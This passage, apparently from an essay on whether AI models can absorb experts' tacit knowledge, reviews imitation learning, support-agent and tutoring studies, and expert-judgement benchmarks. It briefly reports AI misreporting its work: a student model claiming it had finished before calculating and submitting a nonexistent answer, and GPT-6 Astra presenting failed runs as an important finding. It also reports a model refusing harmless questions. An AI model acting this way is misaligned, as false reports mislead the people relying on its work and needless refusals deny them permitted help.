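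The model has only the files, which are identical, so it has no basis for treating applicants differently. After training, it gives approval a probability of 0.6. If it always picks the likelier action, it approves all 100 applicants and matches the lender 60 times. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it matches 52 times on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). Another million such files would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not show which 40 applicants to decline. A larger model would not help either. Recordings of the calls could help if the model could process sound, because a transcript would not capture the lender's impression that someone was reading from a script.

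This problem differs from the psychologists' inconsistency, but the two look the same in the files. A tired lender who declined 40 applicants at random would leave the same record. The method that improved on Goldberg's psychologists would treat the 40 refusals as noise and remove them.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to test whether experts' decisions reflect unrecorded information or just noise. They studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard score uses nine recorded facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, to predict which of these patients are in danger. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine. In 44 of the pairs, physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need the hospital. The physicians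 had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 if they had been guessing.

The physicians therefore used something that the nine facts left out. It may have been whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score does not include. No model trained on those nine facts, however sophisticated, could reproduce what the physicians did. Yet even with this extra information, the physicians were less accurate overall than the score. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more of the dangerous cases.

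The bank could not easily run this test, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Courts have a similar difficulty, because they never learn whether the defendants they detained would have missed a court date. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) estimates how detained defendants would have behaved by using the fact that judges in a large American city received bail cases more or less at random. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release each defendant before trial, and could overrule it. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

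Angelova and colleagues then used the recorded facts to predict the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with the psychologists. The copy did better than the weaker judges, whose departures from it were mostly noise. But the best judges did better than their copy, which suggests that they noticed something useful in the courtroom that the record left out. An employer that wants to preserve the judgement of its best people may therefore find that they are the hardest to copy well. It may also have trouble identifying them, since the two groups of judges had similar experience and could be told apart only with data on how defendants behaved.

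Imitation can sometimes work despite missing information, because the record may contain a trace of it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns but is recorded by a camera without sound. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows exactly when a learner can make up for such gaps, given a diagram of what influences what. In the bank's case, if a vague answer on the phone usually meant that the applicant had recently lost a major customer, a current bank statement might reveal the same thing. No training method will help if nothing in the file varies with the call.

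### The right action for the wrong reason

In the cases so far, the model had no access to the expert's reason for acting. A model can also learn to act on the wrong cue. The standard example, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells, is a model that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard. A brake light on the dashboard is on whenever the human driver is braking. The model can therefore predict most of the driver's braking from the light alone, and it learns to brake when the light is already on. It would do well on recorded journeys but fail on a real one, where the light comes on only after someone has braked.

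*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem of imitation, which can occur even when the data include the real reason for a decision. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), adds that more data can make it worse, because the extra examples strengthen the false connection as well as the true one. The bank could easily have this problem. Suppose the lender's assistant orders a second credit check whenever a call has gone badly. The check then appears in most of the declined files, and the model learns to decline applicants who have one. The model does very well when tested on past decisions. Once it replaces the lender, nobody makes the calls, so nobody orders a second check, and the model approves everyone.

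*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) showed how a model trained to copy an expert can treat its own guesses as evidence. In the experiment, the expert knew which of five levers was correct and usually pulled it. The model was given only its own earlier pulls and some unreliable feedback on them. In the expert's records, each pull was an excellent predictor of the next. The model's first pull was a guess, and in some versions of the game it then repeated that guess indefinitely, so it was right a fifth of the time even after 2,000 pulls. Models that could practise during training did as well as the expert whenever the feedback contained any information, because they learned to ignore their own earlier choices.

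Su, Kumar and colleagues found much the same in language models in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026). They studied a popular method in which a model, the student, learns to imitate a better-informed version of itself, the teacher. Both attempted tasks such as looking something up in a music app, but only the teacher had an instruction explaining what the task required. After training, the student worked in the same brisk way as the teacher but without the teacher's information. In one case it searched the wrong part of the app, reported that it had finished before calculating anything, and submitted an answer that did not exist. One model's average score fell from 12.3 to 5.3, and another's from 13.0 to 0.6.

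The teacher here was a model, not a person, and the student models were small. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, reports that giving the teacher extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse but helped models trained only to follow instructions, so the damage is not inevitable. Still, records of human experts have the same structure. A consultant's letter states a firm conclusion but leaves out much of what the consultant saw and heard. A model trained on thousands of such letters may learn to sound as certain as the consultant would be, even when it lacks the information to justify that certainty.

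Su and colleagues got better results by letting a model read the instruction while it practised tasks it kept failing, and rewarding it for succeeding instead of for resembling the teacher. The two models then scored 27.4 and 32.5 when tested without the instruction, slightly higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Situations that nobody recorded

A model may also fail because the record contains no example of the situation. If a type of fraud turns up in one application in 10,000, a bank with 5,000 recorded decisions has about a 61% chance of having no example of it. Collecting more files helps in this case, unlike in the case of the phone calls.

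Models trained on expert records can handle some unfamiliar situations. After about 15 moves, almost every chess game reaches a position that nobody has played before, but Zhang and colleagues' models coped because new positions resemble old ones. The danger is greatest when the right response differs from the one recorded in the most similar cases. For instance, a fraudulent application may look like an unusually good one.

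Good experts make this problem worse in one respect, because they seldom get into trouble and so their records rarely show how to get out of it. As Swamy and colleagues explain, a model that imitates an expert can make a small mistake and end up in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. One remedy is to let the model act and have the expert show what it should have done at each point. The record then includes the model's mistakes as well as the expert's successes. Seniors correct juniors in a similar way, and both methods take up the expert's time.

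### What the expert was responding to

An expert's ability to explain a judgement makes little difference to whether a model can learn it from records. The mammogram readers could not explain their impressions, but a classifier could learn from their scores because everything they had responded to was in the image. The family doctor could easily explain the urgent home visit, but the record of the call left out the reason, which was what the doctor knew about the family.

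Data can contain much tacit knowledge, including some that Polanyi's apprentice could have acquired only by watching the master. It does so when the records include what the expert saw and heard as well as what they did, and cover enough cases to separate the real reason for an action from things that merely accompany it.

A firm choosing which work to train a model on should therefore consider how much of the information its experts respond to is in the record, rather than how well the experts can explain what they do. Records of bail hearings and home visits leave out much of this information. In customer support by text chat, the model reads the same customer messages as the agent, so the record contains most of what the agent responds to.

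## Two tests of passing expert practice to novices through a model

A model that has learned from experts' records may not improve a junior's own ability. Two studies follow expertise from senior to model to junior, one in customer support by text chat and the other in maths tutoring. In both, novices produced better work by the studies' measures, but it is harder to tell what they learned.

### A tool trained to favour the best agents

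In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered customers' technical questions. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The best support agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem.

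An AI company built the tool on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The company trained the model further on past support chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. It gave more weight to chats by top performers, which is like multiplying their terms in the previous section's loss by a number above one. This makes the model resemble the best agents more than the average one. During a chat, the tool showed the agent links to technical documents and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data.

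The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget covered a limited number of users. On average, 5% of a team had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the tool during the study.

This staggered start let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each agent's change after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. Suppose an agent went from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while similar agents without the tool went from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated effect would be 0.3 problems an hour. The actual average effect was also 0.3, or 15% of the 1.97 problems an hour that agents had solved before. (A 2023 version of the paper gives 14%.) Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved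 hardly changed, so the extra speed did not reduce quality on average.

Managers chose who got the tool and when, and they may have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when the first person in each agent's team got the tool, and the estimate rose to 0.55. A small randomised pilot in August 2020 gave similar results, although the researchers did not know which agents were in its control group.

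Weaker and newer agents gained the most. Agents in the bottom fifth, ranked by speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, solved 36% more problems an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

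One would expect this pattern if the tool was passing the best agents' methods on to everyone else. The wording of the chats also supports this explanation. Among agents with the tool, the similarity between strong and weak agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But agents who send the same suggested replies will write more alike whether or not they have learned anything. The tool also improved agents' English and found documents for them, which has little to do with top agents' judgement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't compare the tool with a version trained on average agents' chats, so the study can't show how much of the 15% came from favouring the best agents.

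It does show that colleagues' experience is most useful for moderately uncommon topics. The tool shortened chats about the most common topics by roughly 10%, moderately uncommon ones by 14% and the rarest by 11%. Even a new agent can reset a password. Few agents have handled many cases of, say, deducting child support from an employee's wages, but the company's records contain the experience of all its agents.

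### What agents did when the tool went down

All of these results measure assisted performance. Agents might have been passing on the tool's good answers without learning anything. If so, they should have slowed down again whenever the tool failed, which it sometimes did for a few minutes to a few hours. On an ordinary day the tool offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, but on the morning of 10 September 2020 that share rose to almost 100% after an engineer's load test crashed the system.

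Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the AI company's records to identify the tool's largest outages. Agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter during those outages than before they had the tool, and about 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working.

The timing suggests that agents had learned something. During outages, agents who had used the tool for three months were faster than they had been before they got it, but those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed many of the tool's suggestions in their first month, and those who had mostly ignored them did not improve however long they had the tool.

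Other explanations are possible. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems at those times. Agents also seem to have been faster without the tool than with it, which is some reason for suspicion. Reading suggestions may take time, but chance or easier chats could also explain the difference. Some outages affected only part of the workforce, so some agents may still have been getting suggestions.

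Ordinary experience is unlikely to explain why three-month users were faster than one-month users, because agents who ignored the suggestions were gaining experience too and did not speed up. Another explanation is harder to rule out. People who take advice may be quicker learners in general, and would have improved more with any kind of training.

The outage test also measured only how long chats took, because the researchers' data did not show whether each chat had solved the problem. An agent could finish sooner by having learned to diagnose faults or just by having picked up a few efficient phrases. The test is therefore good evidence that a few months with the tool did not leave agents helpless without it, but much weaker evidence that they acquired the best agents' judgement.

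*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) examines call-centre agents who never used the AI themselves, so the study did not have to separate what they learned from the help it gave them. At a European financial company with 147 agents, trainers used to pick three of an agent's calls to discuss in each coaching session. In 2023 the company gave the trainers of two of its five teams AI software that analysed every call, including its topic, the agent's style and the time the customer spent on hold. Calls became about 10% shorter overall, 17% shorter for newer agents and 7% shorter for longer-serving ones.

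This improvement was in the agents' own performance. But the software sorted calls into categories the company had defined and did not pass on the best agents' answers. A human trainer decided what to teach, so the study supports using a model to inform teachers more than to replace them.

### Why the best agents did slightly worse

At the software company, the top fifth of agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems once they had the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The tool reproduced the best agents' methods, so it had little to offer them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that its recommendations distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The best agents still followed more recommendations over time, at the same rate as everyone else. Their chats were also used to train the tool, so later versions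 might have learned from fewer original solutions, although the researchers found no decline in its usefulness during the study.

A later experiment found a larger drop among the highest-rated agents. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave a similar assistant to a random half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the average customer rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often.

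Because Alibaba assigned the assistant at random, managers' choices cannot explain this result. Ni and colleagues found that the top agents, who handled several chats at once, spent more time away from each customer and replied more slowly late in a chat. There was little sign that these agents had received worse suggestions or relied on them too much. This suggests the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served them well. The agents had been in the job only a few months, so even novices can have good habits that such a tool disrupts.

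### A tutoring guide inferred from experts' replies

The support agents received ready-made replies. A model could instead analyse what experts do and write a method for novices to apply themselves, which is closer to teaching. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records of online maths tutoring for children in the first to fifth grades. Each record showed a conversation up to a pupil's mistake, then a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. In one, the pupil said that Mike would have 10 cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point for responding. The expert also praised the attempt, then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

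Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these records to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to work out how the experts thought. It produced a guide with eight steps, each with a short explanation:

1. Identify the student's mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Provide a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
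8. Provide positive reinforcement.

The comparison was a guide that earlier researchers had developed through cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors. It has only three steps. The tutor decides what sort of error the pupil has made, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, each time from a list of 7 to 11 options.

Cho and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 500 people online who had never tutored maths, 100 for each of five groups. After exclusions, 85 to 99 remained in each group. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies, and four of the groups also received a guide. Participants then replied to five pupils' mistakes as if they were the tutor. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 on usefulness (how well it helped the pupil find and correct the mistake) and on caring (how much kindness or concern it expressed). The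 table shows how far each group's average was below the score of expert tutors who had replied to the same mistakes.

| Guide that the novices received | Gap to experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any records | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the records but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| From interviews with four expert tutors | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the records with any number of steps | −0.09 |

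The gap was 0.517 points smaller with the eight-step guide than with the interview guide (0.41 to 0.44 by a simpler statistical method). A guide that GPT-4o wrote from the records but had to fit into three steps did no better than the interview guide, so seeing the records was not enough by itself. Having more steps was not enough either, since the guide that GPT-4o wrote without the records had nine.

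### Kinder replies, but perhaps no better teaching

The advantage over the interview guide was in caring, where the difference was 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance (p = 0.646). The second of the eight steps tells novices to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which anyone can do, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interview guide includes encouraging the student as one of many strategies in a long list.

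Cho and colleagues take their result as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. But the four tutors had told their interviewers about encouragement, and the interview guide mentions it, although novices had to decide when to use it. An editor who turned the same interviews into eight concrete instructions might have done as well as GPT-4o. The experiment is better evidence that a model can write clear instructions than that it found something experts could not say.

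The praise may also do little to help pupils. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) class "That's a good try!" as a low-quality reply because it isn't specific to the pupil's attempt. They built an assistant on the same interview-based approach and gave it to a random half of 783 working tutors for about seven weeks. Pupils passed a short test at the end of 66% of lessons when their tutor had the assistant, compared with 62% otherwise. For the lowest-rated tutors, the rates were 65% and 56%. Tutors with the assistant asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and gave less generic praise.

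Interviews with experts can therefore produce a guide that helps children learn, at least when a model turns it into specific suggestions during the lesson. The trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year scores, but pupils switched between tutors with and without the assistant, so most had little exposure to it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the tutors improved when working without the assistant, or compare the guide with one inferred from records.

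Cho and colleagues' results also depend on scores from a model, GPT-4o. To check these scores, they asked eight people with experience of tutoring maths to rate 40 replies. GPT-4o's agreement with the tutors was 0.707 overall, 0.787 for caring and 0.541 for usefulness, where 1 means that two sets of scores rank the replies identically and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4o was therefore less reliable on usefulness, which matters more for learning, and could have missed a real improvement there. Scores from Grok, a different company's model, showed much the same pattern as GPT-4o's.

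A more basic problem is that the scores hardly separate experts from beginners. People with no experience of tutoring maths and no guide scored only 0.84 points below expert tutors, and a page of instructions closed the gap. It seems far more likely that the scores leave out most of what makes a tutor expert than that people learned from one page what usually takes years. Each participant read four lines of conversation and wrote a single reply to each pupil, and no pupil answered. The test therefore couldn't measure how tutors respond when their first explanation fails, which may be the only time an expert's advantage shows.

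There is some evidence that the records contained knowledge about teaching maths. When GPT-4o wrote replies itself, a college's general tips for tutors raised its overall score about as much as the eight-step guide did, but the guide made its replies 0.4 points more useful. Cho and colleagues didn't give the college's tips to novices. Those tips, which required no research, might have made the novices' replies just as caring.

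### What novices can do later, and on new problems

In both studies, a model turned experts' records into guidance that novices could use quickly, within months at the software company and within minutes in the tutoring experiment. The clearest gains were in things a novice can copy straight away, such as a well-phrased reply or a word of encouragement. Neither study shows whether novices also learned when an expert would depart from the usual approach.

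Cho and colleagues tested people only in the session in which they read the guide. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) had the same limitation. It tested people immediately after they lost access to an assistant, and although some of the gain remained, the researchers declined to call it learning. The evidence from the outages covers a longer period, but still only a few months. A support agent can become competent in that time, but a lawyer or radiologist needs years.

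The outages also did not test what happens when the software changes and nobody has worked out the answer yet, because customers were asking ordinary questions about a fairly stable product. When a problem is new, the tool has no good chats to learn from, and the agent has to find the fault unaided. Agents who learned from the tool might be better at this, because it showed them which questions the best agents ask, or worse, because they had solved fewer problems by themselves.

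A company could find out by giving the tool to a random half of its new agents for a year, then taking it away and asking both halves to support a product that none of them had seen. It would need to record both whether they solved the problems and how fast they worked. Bloom and Moore (2026) have registered a study, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, that comes closer to this than the others. A large technology company randomly gave AI assistants to some of its sales and support staff for several quarters in 2024 and 2025, and the researchers are asking whether any gains came from people learning or from weaker workers leaving. They have not yet reported results. The company has since given the tools to everyone, so no group without them remains for a comparison over several years.

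## How much expert judgement current models show

The customer-support tool got its advice from the chats of the company's existing agents. Newer models also learn by practising, which can give them skills that no expert passed on. A model might therefore match a senior's judgement even if every attempt to transfer that judgement had failed.

### Skill that no expert demonstrated

Suppose developers want a model to write programs that schedule deliveries, and they have software that checks whether a schedule works. The model makes 16 attempts and one succeeds. As in training on rubrics, the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the group's average, which here is the one success. In the next round two attempts might succeed, giving the algorithm more successes to reinforce.

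Nobody has shown the model how to schedule deliveries. If a successful attempt used a method that no human scheduler had tried, training would still reinforce it, whereas imitation learning would push the model back towards what the expert did. Some chess programs have become stronger than any human player by practising like this.

If all 16 attempts fail, however, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Somebody also has to be able to check the result. A program is easy to check, but a lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract was sound, and even then won't know how a different contract would have turned out.

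*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) measures judgement on some long projects without needing an expert to say which choice was right. It takes points in AI agents' recorded work where there were two possible directions, runs both to the end, and counts how often a model picks the one that turned out better. This method requires trying both options, which is possible when a company builds software but not when a law firm negotiates a deal.

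### Choosing experiments against 24 experts

Researchers expect that learning to judge which experiment to run next takes years. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this judgement on eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting training data. They wrote the problems and kept them secret so that no model could have seen a solution. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate model always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

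The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about their topic beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt was the baseline for scoring the models. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needed 20, the model scored 2.

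Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

The test suited models in one respect, because everyone got a quick and reliable score after each experiment, whereas researchers often have to judge their own progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four of the problems, the results of two older models roughly halved. With so few problems the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried this harder version.

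Of the models' submitted solutions, 540 were checked for new ideas, and none used a component missing from the published literature. The experts' solutions did not either, so this result does not show a limit specific to models.

*TasteVal* sets the problem in advance, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. The evidence on that skill is less favourable to models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. *rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper, and found that most were sound but few opened a new direction.

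### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and succeeds if human evaluators judge that its work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

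Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement because they had found that work could meet every item on a rubric and still fall below professional standards, as with the contract review that scored 100.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase up to mid-2026 came from changes to the agents' setup rather than better models. Agents were given professional design software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result.

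Models also struggled to judge the work. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A junior who asks a model whether a piece of work is good enough may get a similarly generous answer.

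### Office work

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in fields including finance, government and health care. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience provided the tasks. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 led in September 2025, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of 220 tasks. In later results the top model reached roughly 74%, counting ties as successes, so the professional's work won only about a quarter of the comparisons.

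Models did less well when Epoch AI's staff tested them on the staff's own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the output by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that met all of them. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and again none met that standard.

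The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding, but worse on judgement and on picking up patterns from examples. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics, and it still produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer drew a simple one. A junior designer learns a house style from such examples, usually without written rules. However, the researchers had dropped an easier chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it, so the 65% leaves out some work that models can do.

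GDPval measures which of two pieces of work is better, while Epoch tested whether its own staff could use a model's work without corrections. Models can therefore do very well on one test and fail the other. A firm that wants to replace a senior's final check needs work it can use without corrections.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that are good at hard problems can also be trusted with easy ones, as people usually assume of a person. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and most people can answer each question within a minute or two. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

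The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model got all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8%. Opus 5.5, which beat the experts at choosing experiments, scored only 63.0%, and would have scored about 67% if it had not refused some harmless questions.

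Requiring 16 correct answers in a row is a severe test, because a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). The questions also came from a pool that at least one model had already got wrong, and individual people got only 90.8% of the original questions right. The study did not ask those people to answer 16 times, so it does not show that they are more consistent than the best models.

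The results show that models and people find different things difficult. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models did poorly. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. Seniors can guess which parts of a junior's work need checking because they once found the same things hard, but that experience is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

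### Which objections survive

Recorded work already contains a good deal of tacit knowledge, as the mammogram scores showed, and a model that practises can also find methods that appear in no record. *TasteVal* doesn't show how Opus 5.5 learned to choose experiments, but it does rule out looking up the answers. Sceptics would therefore be wrong to argue, as a general claim, that a language model contains only what people have recorded and so can't acquire tacit knowledge, however high it scores.

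A narrower, more defensible claim is that a model can learn a skill only from records or from practice with results that someone can check. Where neither exists, as with a lawyer's sense of which client will panic in a dispute, a model has no obvious way to acquire the skill. Models also sometimes fall back on what they have seen most often. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of noticing the question's actual wording.

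Another objection is that the hard part of a benchmark task, working out what the client needs, is done before the model starts. Clients rarely explain a problem completely, and finding out what they need is much of a senior's job. The best support agents, for instance, asked more questions before suggesting a solution. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional who did the original work supplied the brief and the files, and Mazeika and colleagues followed up on anything missing and excluded projects that required talking to people. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is still progress, since the early agents had equally complete briefs. But it measures performance on well-described work, and is little evidence of whether a model would notice that the client had asked for the wrong thing.

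The objection that models lack knowledge of a particular client or firm still holds almost entirely, because these tests hardly measure that knowledge. It comes from long acquaintance, like the family doctor's with the sick child's family. An outside expert would lack it too, so it is fair to say that a model matches a senior freelancer who has just met the client, but not the partner who has advised that client for ten years. Firms can close some of the gap by giving models their files and unwritten rules, as Siemens did with its two experts, but Epoch's cluttered chart suggests that supplying the material is not always enough.

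### Matching an expert without knowing what the expert knows

A model that performs as well as an expert gets comparable results on some set of tasks, but it may not have the expert's knowledge. Goldberg's formulas gave more accurate diagnoses than the psychologists whose judgements they copied, but a trainee who studied one would have learned very little about psychology beyond the formula's eleven weights.

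In *TasteVal*, Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, roughly level with the best experts given the uncertainty. But the strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and did well by other means, so a junior who copied its habits would not learn to tell a real improvement from luck. Hong and colleagues saw a similar lack of caution in GPT-6 Astra, which ran an experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

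This may not matter to someone who only needs the answer, but a junior also needs the reason, because it shows when the answer would change. In the contract example, the danger lay in borrowing to build a production line. A junior who remembers only "don't sign" will give the same advice to a client who already has a suitable line running and might safely accept the same terms.

A model can also write out a reason for its answer, but training on results rewards the answer without checking whether the model reached it that way. The written reasoning and the answer can even disagree. Kelly and colleagues found 132 errors in simple text tasks, mostly by small models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different answer.

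Experts' explanations are also unreliable, as the surgeons showed. A reason helps the junior if it can be tested, whether it comes from an expert or a model. The junior can read the contract's cancellation clause and ask the client whether it would need to borrow. But if a model's reason is that this customer is unlikely to use the clause, the junior cannot tell whether that reflects anything about the customer or is just a common statement in such advice.

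## Who gains when expertise becomes data

The surgeons left out many steps even though they were trying to be thorough. Other experts may leave things out on purpose, because once their knowledge is in a model, an employer or developer can use it without them.

Suppose a café chain owns a shop whose manager knows what the neighbourhood will buy. Together they make a profit of $100,000 a year, and neither can make anything without the other, so they split it equally. The chain then trains a model on the manager's knowledge, and could now make $80,000 by replacing the manager with a newcomer who follows the model's advice. The manager now adds only $20,000, which they split equally, so the manager's share falls to $10,000. If the manager had held back enough knowledge that the chain could make only $40,000 with the newcomer, the manager's share would have been $30,000, because each dollar of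 profit that the chain can't make without the manager adds 50 cents to that share.

### Knowledge that a firm can own

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) analyses bargains of this sort. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning cannot work because the knowledge it requires is scattered among people on the spot, and much of it is tacit.

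Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. The three first agree who owns the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put in, for example by learning local tastes, which no contract can specify in advance. Finally they divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. Imagine that the three arrive at the negotiation in random order, and each receives, on average, what their arrival adds. Half the time a manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what that manager could earn alone. A sixth of the time the manager joins headquarters without the other manager, and a third of the time the manager completes the group. So a manager's reward for extra effort is

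½ × (what it adds alone) + ⅙ × (what it adds with headquarters) + ⅓ × (what it adds in the full group)

In the first case, nobody can separate local knowledge from the manager who has it, so a café is worthless without its manager. If headquarters owns the café, a manager who leaves has nowhere to use the knowledge. The first term is then zero, and the manager has less reason to learn what customers like. If the manager owns the café, the term is no longer zero. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, because it can't use the café without the manager. The three therefore produce more in total when the managers own the cafés and make the decisions, as Hayek would have expected.

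AI changes this by turning the knowledge into something that a firm can store, copy and own. Headquarters can now hold the café and the knowledge together, and earn something even if the manager leaves. It can also coordinate the cafés, which multiplies the value of effort by a number λ. If α is the fraction of that value, before coordination, that a manager with a café could obtain alone, central ownership is certain to produce more when

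λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the manager's reward, in which the first term has three times the weight of the second. If managers could obtain 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 1.6. Central ownership can also be the better arrangement below that threshold, because it gives headquarters a stronger reason to invest.

Headquarters also needs to be able to keep track of everything it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N cafés, of which headquarters can follow only K, and the condition becomes

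λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If there were 100 cafés, α were still 20% and headquarters could follow ten of them, λ would have to exceed 12. If AI let headquarters follow all 100, λ would have to exceed only 1.2.

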